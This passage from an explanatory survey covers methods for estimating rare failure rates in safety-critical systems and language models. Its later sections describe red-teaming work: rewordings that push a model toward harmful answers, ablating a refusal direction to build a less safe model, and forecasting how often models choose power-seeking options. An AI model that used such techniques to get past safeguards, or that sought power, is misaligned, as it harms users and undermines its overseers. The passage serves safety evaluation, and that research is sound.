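Bayesian statistics can take that confidence into account. Before the test, the assessor states how probable each possible failure rate is, which is called a prior distribution, and then updates those probabilities using the results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution. When there are few or no failures, the answer can depend heavily on details of the prior that the assessor chose for mathematical convenience.

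*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most g", where g is the engineers' goal. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

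Suppose the assessor wants to be 95% confident that a car's death rate per mile is no higher than the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10^−8. The engineers aimed for a rate 100 times lower, so g = p/100, and the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. If the test produces no deaths, the worst prior puts the whole 90% exactly at g and the other 10% just above p. Among the good rates, g makes a clean record least likely, and among the unacceptable ones, a rate just above p makes it most likely. With θ for the initial confidence, the confidence after n clean miles is

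θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

After 69 million miles without a death, the probability that the car meets the goal reaches 95%. A car that met the goal would complete those miles without a death with probability 0.99, and a car just above the human rate would do so with probability 0.47. Weighting these by the prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.893 and 0.047, and the first number is 95% of the total. This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the two kinds of "95% confidence" mean very different things. Kalra and Paddock's figure limits how often a bad car would pass, whereas the Bayesian figure is the probability that this car is good.

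How much the method saves depends on the initial confidence. With 80% confidence instead of 90%, the same formula gives 144 million miles, and with 50% it gives 273 million, which saves almost nothing. If one death occurs during the test, the assessor needs about 1.6 billion miles. This figure assumes a lower limit of 10^−15 deaths per mile, which Zhao and colleagues suggest because even perfect software can't prevent a tyre from bursting. After a death, the worst prior puts the 90% at that limit. A car that safe would almost never be involved in a death, so the death is strong evidence that the car isn't a good one.

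So the assessor has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues would start by asking what share of similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini had already shown that a short history justifies little confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n past uses, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the assessor needs eight earlier successes and no failures, all in systems that really are similar. Those successes are also hard to confirm, because showing that a system's death rate is one-hundredth of the human rate would take about 27.5 billion miles of driving without a death, if driving were the only evidence.

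The evidence therefore has to come largely from how the system works. Zhao and colleagues point to safety subsystems that do something simple, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, and that need not use machine learning. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods and have some grounds to think it has no faults, which they lack for the driving software as a whole. The 2022 paper *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* treats simple protection software as possibly free of faults, but not software that relies on machine learning to drive.

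The hospital could similarly add a few lines of ordinary code that block any dose above a fixed maximum. An engineer can understand those lines completely without understanding the program that recommends the doses. This justifies confidence that doses above the maximum will be blocked, but not that a normal dose won't be lethal in combination with another drug.

Even a justified prior can lead to false confidence if the test records leave out too much. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that decides whether to override a car's driving software. It can fail by stepping in when it shouldn't or by not stepping in when it should. If the log counts failures but doesn't record which kind each one was, an assessor who assumes the worst to be careful may still reach a dangerously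 optimistic conclusion. Recording the kind of failure can be difficult, because when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini says that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. The Bayesian reply therefore lowers the required number of trials, about 3/p, only for an auditor who knows something about the design, and only as far as the auditor can justify that knowledge.

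### Measuring distance on the scale of the rare inputs

Property testing responds to rare events by changing the definition of distance. Consider an alarm connected to 100 sensors that sounds for only about 1,000 of the 2^100 combinations of readings. In the standard model, the distance between this alarm and one that never sounds is almost zero. Chen, Pires and colleagues (2025) note in *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* that any function that outputs 1 on less than a fraction ε of inputs is ε-close to the function that always outputs 0. If the alarm that never sounds has the property under test, a tester can accept the real alarm without examining it.

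Chen, De and colleagues (2024), in *Relative-error monotonicity testing*, proposed dividing by the number of inputs on which the function outputs 1:

relative distance from f to g = (number of inputs on which f and g differ) / (number of inputs on which f outputs 1).

If a second alarm sounds for 900 of the original 1,000 combinations and for 100 others, the two alarms differ on 200 combinations. Their relative distance is 0.2, while their ordinary distance is about 10^−28. The alarm that never sounds has a relative distance of 1 from the original.

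An auditor who could only make queries would rarely find a combination that sets off the alarm. Relative-error testing therefore also provides random examples of inputs on which f outputs 1. The auditor still needs queries to find out where the alarm stays silent, because an alarm that always sounds would agree with every example.

The examples help in testing monotonicity, for instance, which here means that tripping another sensor never silences the alarm. The auditor takes a random combination that sets off the alarm, trips one more sensor and checks that the alarm still sounds. If a monotone alarm sounds with k sensors untripped, it must also sound when any of those k are tripped, which makes 2^k combinations in all. A monotone alarm that sounds for only N combinations therefore has at most log₂ N untripped sensors in any of them. If N is 1,000, the auditor has at most nine sensors to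 choose from, even if there are a million in total.

Chen and colleagues show that if the alarm is ε-far from monotone in relative distance, each check finds a violation with probability at least about ε/(2 log N). For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that probability is roughly one in 200, so about 600 checks give 95% confidence. They also give a version for an auditor who doesn't know N. For such rare outputs, their test takes fewer queries than the standard monotonicity test on a long form, even though relative distance is a stricter standard of closeness.

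For most classes that researchers have studied, meeting the stricter standard takes little extra work. The table compares the two models for a fixed ε, ignoring logarithmic factors except where they are the main term.

| Class of functions with n variables | Standard model, queries | Relative error, queries and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | constant | constant |
| k-juntas | about k | about k |
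| Monotone functions that output 1 on N inputs | about √n | between (log N)^(2/3) and log N |
| DNF formulas with s terms | about s | polynomial in s |
| Halfspaces | constant | at least about log n |

A DNF formula outputs 1 if at least one of several conjunctions, called its terms, is true. In the standard model, a tester can ignore long terms because they are true on few inputs. With relative error, long terms may account for every input on which the function outputs 1. In *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error*, Chen, Pires and colleagues (2026) therefore sort the terms into groups. The terms in each group share one long conjunction and otherwise depend on only a few variables. The tester examines each group separately and adds up how many terms the groups need. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas the earlier approach needed n raised to a power that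 grew with log(s/ε).

Halfspaces are the exception. Chen, De and colleagues (2026), in *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error*, consider functions that output 1 only on inputs that differ from a secret centre in at most a set number of answers. Each such function is a halfspace, and almost all the inputs on which it outputs 1 lie at the very edge of that region. A dishonest version changes many of the outputs at the edge. To notice, the auditor has to query edge inputs that aren't close to its examples, but it can't construct them without knowing roughly where the centre is, and fewer than about log n examples don't reveal enough to work that out.

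If the inputs are Gaussian, the auditor can do better. Chen, De and colleagues (2026), in *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces*, give a tester for which the number of queries and examples doesn't depend on n, if the auditor already has an accurate estimate of p, the probability that the function outputs 1. But that number grows as log^13(1/p)/ε^14. For p = 10^−6 and ε = 0.1, it is more than 10^28, even before any constant factor, so the result is of theoretical interest only. If the auditor has only a lower bound on p, the number grows as √n, which is still fewer than learning requires.

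### Who supplies the examples?

*DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* names fault detection as one area where relative distance matters. For the hospital's program, let f output 1 on a patient record if the program recommends a lethal dose for that patient, and 0 otherwise. The program is safe exactly when f always outputs 0. If the program makes even one lethal recommendation, f is at relative distance 1 from the function that always outputs 0, so under this stricter definition a program that rarely fails no longer counts as close to a safe one.

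But the auditor would also need random examples of patient records that lead to lethal recommendations. One such example would settle the audit. Without any, the auditor must search, and q queries find a single bad record with probability at most q/N. Checking a system for failures that nobody has yet seen is a reasonable testing scenario without any access to positive examples, though Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they found such a scenario difficult to imagine.

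After release, an auditor may have examples of failures from incident reports, and can then use relative error to address a narrower question. Suppose the hospital has collected reports of dangerous recommendations, and the developer claims that they occur only for patients who take a certain blood thinner. If more than 5% of all failures involved other patients, a random sample of 59 failures would include at least one such case with probability at least 95%. The auditor can also query the program about patients on the blood thinner to see how often it fails for them. But incident reports are seldom a random sample of failures. Doctors notice an absurd dose more readily than one that is slightly too high, so the unreported failures may have a different cause.

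## Estimating failure rates too low to observe by sampling

By the 3/p rule, the hospital's auditor needs about 3 million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. An auditor who can run only 65,000 trials will probably see no failures, whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a trillion. Several researchers have tried to estimate such rates anyway, using information that a count of failures ignores. For example, the auditor may know which inputs are more dangerous, or may be able to measure how close the system came to failing.

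### Sampling where failures are common

Suppose one patient in 100,000 is a newborn with kidney failure, and a hospital's program recommends a lethal dose for 10% of these newborns and for nobody else. The program's failure rate is then one in a million. An auditor who suspects this group can fill half of a 1,000-record test with these newborns, and the program will recommend a lethal dose for about 50 of the 500.

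The auditor then must correct for the choice of patients. The newborns are 50,000 times as common in the test as in the hospital, so each failure among them counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. Fifty failures add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 records gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million. With randomly chosen patients, the auditor would need about 50 million records to see 50 failures.

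Statisticians call this importance sampling, and they call the distribution of test inputs the proposal distribution. For k test inputs, the estimate is

(1/k) · Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of input x in real use, q(x) is its probability in the test, and h(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The average of this estimate over many repeated tests equals the true rate, provided that q gives some chance to every input on which the system can fail.

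Being right on average doesn't help much if the proposal distribution rarely samples some of the failures. Say the program also recommends a lethal dose for one in 100,000 of the other patients, which raises the true rate to 11 in a million. The test includes only 500 of those patients, so it has about a 0.5% chance of including one who gets a lethal dose. If it does, the estimate jumps to about 2,000 in a million. The other 99.5% of the time, the auditor still reports about one in a million, which is 11 times too low. The average across tests is correct, but repeating the test a few times would probably give the same wrong answer.

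### Small transformers with known failure rates

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on language models in cases where they could measure the true rate. They used three small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. In this experiment, the model always output the token with the highest score, and a "failure" meant outputting one particular token.

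The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 random tokens from eight distributions, including Spanish text and Python code. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then selected tokens that the model had chosen at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had to estimate those rates from about 65,000 inputs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One calculated how much each input token tended to raise the target's score, then sampled the helpful tokens more often, choosing the token at each position independently. The other took a random walk through the possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score, so it could also find tokens that only matter in combination. Both methods require the auditor to know the target token and the exact probability of every input.

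Wu and Hilton also tried a method they call activation extrapolation. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. For each random input, their main version splits the last set of activations into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,000 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how often the network would output the target token. The auditor must still name the target and have random inputs to run, but never has to find an input that triggers it. However, the method assumes that the two parts vary independently. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, which they attribute to this assumption.

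They scored each estimate s of a true rate r with the loss

r/s − ln(r/s) − 1,

which is 0 for a perfect estimate. On the four-layer model, the random walk had an average loss of 1.48 and activation extrapolation 2.16. Giving every token the same well-chosen number, which is about the best that random sampling could do here, had a loss of 2.62. To put these numbers in perspective, an estimate has a loss of 1.48 if it is about 4 times too low or 11 times too high, and 2.62 if it is about 5 times too low or 36 times too high. So even the best method left large errors.

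Importance sampling did better here, but it has to find inputs that cause the failure, which isn't always possible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that looks random. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but we can estimate the probability of that hash as 1 in 2^256 by treating the output as random. This is one reason Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for failures. Other researchers have tried to estimate such probabilities from a network's weights without running it.

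### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Multilevel splitting, another way to reach rare failures, needs a measure of how close the system came to failing. For the dosing program, the auditor could express each recommended dose as a percentage of the lethal dose for that patient. Suppose one random patient in ten gets more than 30%. The auditor keeps those patients and creates new ones by making small random changes to their records, discarding any change that brings the dose back below 30%. If one in ten of the new patients gets more than 45%, the auditor repeats the process with 45% as the threshold. If it takes six steps to reach 100%, the estimated failure rate is (1/10)^6, or one in a million, although each step only had to estimate a one-in-ten chance.

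For this to work, the new records have to be as varied as those of real patients above the threshold, so the auditor must know how common different records are. The dose must also approach the lethal level gradually. If the program occasionally confuses milligrams with micrograms, a patient whose dose looks normal may be one small change away from a lethal dose, and raising the threshold step by step doesn't lead the auditor to that change.

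Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this idea to Wu and Hilton's transformers. They measured nearness to failure by the gap between the target token's score and the highest other score. They varied the activations rather than the text, because text can't change by small amounts. Their program starts with 2,000 sets of activations. Each round keeps the 40% closest to producing the target, copies these until there are 2,000 again, and makes 900 small random moves from each. It takes about 23 rounds to reach a probability of one in a billion.

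The random moves depend on a formula for how common each set of activations is, and the formula can only approximate the real distribution. Parulekar and Liu chose one that makes extreme values more common than a Gaussian does. On strings of hexadecimal digits, where the method performed worst, one of 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 11 of 12 when using a Gaussian. An auditor wouldn't have found these errors by repeating the calculation, because repeated runs for the same token mostly gave nearly identical answers. The method can also count activations that no actual text would produce.

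### How to score an estimate of zero

When importance sampling finds no failures, it estimates a rate of zero, which makes Wu and Hilton's loss infinite. They dealt with this by calibrating each method, fitting a formula to its outputs using the true rates of other tokens. The formula replaces zeros with a small positive number. An auditor who doesn't know any true rates can't calibrate this way.

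Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite:

B(r, s) = ∫ (t − r) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from the true rate r to the estimate s.

A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when s is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the loss equals Wu and Hilton's, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. With α = 1.5, the two losses are equal, apart from a small effect of ε. Parulekar and Liu also weight the losses so that a tenfold error gives about the same loss for a rate of 10^−5 as for 10^−9.

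This loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that an auditor unsure of the true rate does best by reporting its expected value. Some natural alternatives lack this property. Suppose an auditor thinks the rate is equally likely to be 10^−4 or 10^−8. The expected rate is about 5 × 10^−5, but if the loss is the squared error of the logarithm, the auditor does best by reporting 10^−6, which is 50 times lower.

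The choice of loss changes which method looks best. The table gives average losses on the four-layer model, which are comparable only within a column. The first column comes from Wu and Hilton, and the other two come from Parulekar and Liu, who also corrected an error in the published code for activation extrapolation.

| Method | Calibrated on known rates, α = 2 | Not calibrated, α = 1.5 | Not calibrated, α = 2 |
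|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Activation extrapolation | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | not run | 28 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling performs best only with calibration, because without it, estimates of zero are penalized heavily. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it does best when underestimates are penalized more than overestimates. An auditor worried about a catastrophic failure might therefore prefer it, while one who has to investigate every alarm might prefer splitting.

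Even the lowest "true" rates are uncertain. A token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the measured rate has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 times, splitting no longer beat activation extrapolation on every model with α = 1.5. Still, no other experiment in this area has checked estimates against measured rates this low in such detail. It covered only single tokens, random strings and networks of up to four layers. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. The failures that matter in practice usually involve long responses or sequences of actions.

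### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Large language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same query can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of queries.

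Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has halved while the number of queries grew tenfold. If this continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10^−2, and the most dangerous of 100,000 will have one of 10^−1. Jones and colleagues fit a trend of this form to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They justify it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Under fairly general conditions, the theory gives three possible kinds of trend, and they assume one of them.

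In the main experiment by Jones and colleagues, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To avoid sampling very many answers, the researchers calculated the probability of getting one fixed sentence that contained such instructions. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, though the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of 50. Fitting a bell curve to the whole test set gave an average error of about a factor of 250 and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for their method.

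A fixed sentence does not represent harmful answers in general well, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. They predicted whether the most dangerous query would succeed in more than half of attempts, and were right 75% of the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05 in the highest probability. That error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad option, which is when a forecast matters most.

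In these experiments, the larger set was at most about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this. The auditor also needs test queries that resemble those in real use. Even if they do, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing a wording that reliably defeats the model's safeguards but appears in only one query in 50,000. The auditor could not then tell from the ten highest probabilities that such queries exist.

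### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

The fixed sentence was needed because estimating a query's elicitation probability by sampling takes so many answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number with importance sampling, using a less safe version of the model being tested as the proposal distribution.

To show how often rare answers matter, they first put 313 harmful questions to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to refuse such requests. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

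To build the unsafe version, they compare the model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference gives a direction associated with refusing, which they partly remove from the activations while the model runs. The altered model refuses less often, so harmful answers are more common. They then weight each harmful answer in proportion to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

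The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer the original could. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into each step, or by letting the altered model write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. They test different settings on a tenth of the questions and choose the one that should give the most stable estimates. The auditor needs the model's weights and an automated judge that recognises harmful answers, but doesn't have to specify a harmful answer's exact words.

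They report that this matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 10^−4. But they compared their estimates with only 10,000 ordinary samples, and an answer with a probability of 10^−4 has a 37% chance of never appearing in that many. They also left out questions with no harmful answers, so the comparison gives little information about rates near 10^−4 and almost none about much lower ones.

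The comparison also can't reveal the judge's mistakes, because both estimates rely on the same judge. If the judge wrongly labels one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, both estimates will be about 10^−3 even for a model that never gives harmful answers.

Estimates for one wording may not apply to another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each. The rewordings weren't meant to defeat the safeguards, but the estimated probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama would give a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful rewording. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers, but it couldn't confirm the tiny estimates for the original questions.

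They also used estimates for 30% of the reworded questions to accurately predict the highest risks among the other 70%. This forecast is much easier than those of Jones and colleagues, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first. All the experiments used single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering.

### Knowing which failure to look for

None of these methods requires the auditor to reconstruct the model or explain its mechanism, though some use information from inside it. An auditor who estimates how often a transformer produces one token still can't predict its output on most inputs. Angell and colleagues found the direction associated with refusing by subtracting one average from another, without working out how the model produces refusals.

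The auditor does have to say which failure to estimate. In the transformer experiments, that meant naming a token, and an auditor could in principle go through all of the about 48,000 tokens in a vocabulary. But nobody can list all the harmful things a language model might write or do. A judge covers many of them at once, but only those it can recognise, and an unsafe version made by weakening refusals may not make other failures more common. If the hospital's auditor estimates the rate of lethal overdoses, the result doesn't include patients who die because the program recommended too little of a drug.

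## How explaining a network's mechanism can make checking cheaper

A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine its output on every input, including inputs that no auditor would think to try. An auditor who can inspect the weights might find a failure that random trials would miss. But nobody can tell what a large network will do just by looking at its weights, and nobody can run it on every possible input. An explanation of the network's mechanism could let the auditor work out its behaviour from the weights without trying every input.

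### Testing a network by reading some of its weights

For some questions, the auditor may only need to know the general form of the network. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) studies a tester that queries individual weights instead of outputs. In the paper's simplest case, the network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, and m hidden nodes. Each hidden node computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, with weights between −1 and 1, and replaces a negative sum with 0 (a ReLU). The output node computes a weighted sum of the hidden nodes' values, with weights in the same range. The network outputs 1 if this sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

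The auditor wants to know whether the network always outputs 0. The hospital can put its question about lethal doses in this form by adding to its dosing network a check that outputs 1 whenever the recommended dose is lethal.

Answering this question exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient method that worked for every network would also solve many problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. One such problem is deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same sum. Czumaj and Sohler turn any such list into a network with three hidden nodes and one input per number. Setting an input to 1 puts its number in the first group. Two hidden nodes measure how far that group's sum is above or below half the total, and they push the output toward 0. The third pushes it toward 1, but too weakly to outweigh even the smallest imbalance. The network therefore outputs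 1 only when the two sums are equal, so if no equal division exists, it outputs 0 on every input.

A tester has an easier task, because it may accept networks that are close to having the property. Czumaj and Sohler call a network (ε, δ)-close to always outputting 0 if changing at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer can produce a network that outputs 1 on at most a fraction δ of inputs, with all inputs counting equally. Otherwise the network is (ε, δ)-far, and the tester should reject it.

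Their tester examines a small random piece of the network:

1. It picks s inputs and t hidden nodes at random, and reads the weights that connect them to each other and to the output.
2. It tries every setting of the s inputs, with all other inputs at 0.
3. For each setting, it scales up the total at the output node to make up for the missing nodes.
4. It rejects if any scaled total exceeds εnm/16.

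The numbers s and t depend on ε and on the error probability the auditor allows, but not on the size of the network. The tester reads in total a number of weights proportional to 1/ε^6, up to a logarithmic factor.

A far network must have some input that gives the full network a total above εnm/8. If it had none, someone could repair it by choosing εm hidden nodes that push the output up, and setting their incoming weights to 1 and their outgoing weights to −1. Each of these nodes would then subtract the number of ones in the input. Nearly every input has at least n/4 ones, so together the nodes would subtract enough to make the network output 0. (If fewer than εm nodes push the output up, setting their outgoing weights to 0 is enough.) The random piece estimates the full network's total on such an input to within εnm/16, so the tester probably rejects.

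Every setting that the tester tries is also a possible input to the full network, so if the network always outputs 0, its total is never positive on any of these settings. Leaving out most of the hidden nodes probably doesn't change the scaled total enough to push it over the threshold.

Random inputs can miss failures that this tester finds. Czumaj and Sohler describe a network with two groups of inputs, the second twice as large as the first. The network outputs 1 only if the first group contains more than twice as many ones as the second. In a random input, the second group usually has about twice as many ones as the first. If the groups contain 20,000 and 40,000 inputs, fewer than one random input in 10^1000 makes the network output 1. But an input with all ones in the first group and all zeros in the second meets the condition by a wide margin, and the tester tries that kind of setting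 on its random piece.

The reduction in work is only theoretical so far. Czumaj and Sohler didn't try to keep the constants small. For ε = 0.1 and an error probability of 1/3, their tester, as stated, would read about 10^22 weights, far more than any existing network has. It would also have to try more than 2^350,000,000 settings. With ℓ hidden layers, the number of weights it reads grows as 1/ε^(8ℓ), which is 10^80 for ten layers and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

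### When the auditor doesn't know which inputs are common

The tester also relies on all inputs counting equally. Czumaj and Sohler considered an auditor who doesn't know the distribution of inputs but can draw random ones and look up their individual bits. They proved that for every constant k > 1, this auditor needs at least on the order of n^(1−1/k) queries to test whether a network always outputs 0. The number of queries must therefore grow almost in proportion to n, the number of input bits.

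For k = 2, the proof divides the inputs into secret pairs, and in every real case exactly one pair is on. Half of the hidden nodes raise the output and half lower it. Every weight into a hidden node is 1 or −1. If the two weights from a pair are chosen independently, with 1 and −1 equally likely, their sum is 2 a quarter of the time, −2 a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. The ReLU replaces −2 with 0, so the average is 0.5. If the two weights always match, their sum is 2 half the time and −2 half the time, so the average after the ReLU is 1.

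In one kind of network, the weights into the nodes that push the output up are independent, and in the other kind they match within each pair. The nodes that push the output down average about 0.56 in both, so the first kind almost certainly always outputs 0, while the second outputs 1 in the real cases. To tell them apart, the auditor has to read weights from both members of some pair. If it doesn't know the pairs, it needs on the order of √n queries, for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Drawing real cases doesn't help much, because each has only two ones among its n bits and finding them takes on the order of n look-ups.

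### Close to a network that does nothing

Even when all inputs are equally common, passing the test establishes very little. Czumaj and Sohler prove that unless ε or δ is very small, every network with one hidden layer is (ε, δ)-close to one of two trivial functions. One always outputs 0, and the other outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Any network with a million input nodes and a few thousand hidden nodes can be made to give the same output on 99% of inputs by changing about half a percent of the weights in each layer. Both trivial functions are monotone, so a tester for monotonicity can accept every network without reading any weights.

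A network that outputs 1 on half of all inputs can therefore be close to one that always outputs 0, and the tester may accept it. For the hospital, a pass would mean that someone could make the check output 0 on almost all inputs by changing a few of the weights. But the patients get their doses from the unchanged network. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron defend approximate testing by arguing that it takes an engineer little work to repair a design that passes, but this defence applies here only if somebody makes the repair. The repair in the proof would also make the network useless for anything else, because it overrides the other nodes.

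This tester reads a network's weights without explaining how the network works. It relies on facts that hold for every network of the same form, whether its weights are trained or random.

### Shorter proofs for a network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to use an explanation of a particular network to prove how accurate that network is. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, few enough to test them all, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

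Gross and colleagues then studied one model to work out how it finds the largest number, and measurements confirmed the same mechanism in all 151 models. A transformer contains attention heads, which give each item in a sequence a weight and pass on a weighted mixture of the items. These models have a single head, and the weight it gives a number becomes about 3.4 times as large each time the number goes up by 1. In the sequence 5, 12, 40, 41, the 41 should get about 77% of the weight and the 40 nearly all the rest. The head copies whatever it gives weight to, so the largest number usually gets the highest score.

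Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The second is a record of running that program on one model's weights, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that model. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Wherever the program skips part of the model's calculation, the guarantee has to allow for the most that part could reduce accuracy.

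The longest proof runs the model on every sequence. A shorter one uses the fact that the head passes on a weighted average. This means that if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on a related sequence with four, so the program can skip most sequences with four. Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention grows with the size of a number. They treat all numbers well below the largest as a single case and assume these have the worst possible effect on the model's answer. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

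| What the program does | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also groups the smaller numbers, and separates out averages | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Groups the smaller numbers without separating out averages | about 2 million | 34.9% |

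The last two proofs are about equally long, but one guarantees twice the accuracy because it uses an extra fact about the model. Suppose the program needs the lowest possible sum of two quantities that depend on the same number. If the first quantity is 0 for one number and 10 for another, and the second is 10 for the first number and 0 for the other, the sum is always 10. A program that finds each minimum separately and adds them gets 0. Gross and colleagues knew that some quantities in the model depend almost entirely on one number, so they moved the average effect of that number into the other quantity before finding the minimum, which removes most of the error.

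To measure how much insight a proof uses, the researchers counted the values still needed to describe the model's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions about the model's structure. With no insight, about a billion values are needed, one score for each of the 64 possible answers to each sequence. The second proof in the table leaves about 16,000 and the third about 8,000. Across all 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained.

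The explanation also has to be accurate. In models where the size of a number accounted for more of the attention pattern, proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy. A better explanation should therefore give a shorter proof or a tighter guarantee, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network.

Gross and colleagues had trouble shortening the proofs further. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the final product caused only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would have taken less work, but the proof then had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. The actual errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but the researchers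 could show this only by multiplying out the matrices. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. In a model with dozens of layers, the errors would have many more chances to compound.

The comparison also overstates the benefit of explanation, because it measures the short proofs against trying every sequence. An auditor who would accept 95% confidence could test 299 random sequences and, if the model made no mistakes, conclude that its accuracy is at least 99%. Sampling can't provide the certainty of a proof, but it takes little work and doesn't require anyone to find the mechanism first. Proof length also doesn't include the researchers' own effort, though they could reuse the same strategies on every model. They concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the models. How much such explanations help people audit full-sized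 models is disputed.

### The matching sampling principle

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to avoid the compounding errors is to estimate what typically happens instead of guaranteeing what happens in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, has made this its main research programme. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of estimating a network's behaviour from its structure at least as well as random sampling can.

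Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If an explanation of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. An auditor could estimate the three probabilities with about 3 million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10^18. But if the explanation is wrong and the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

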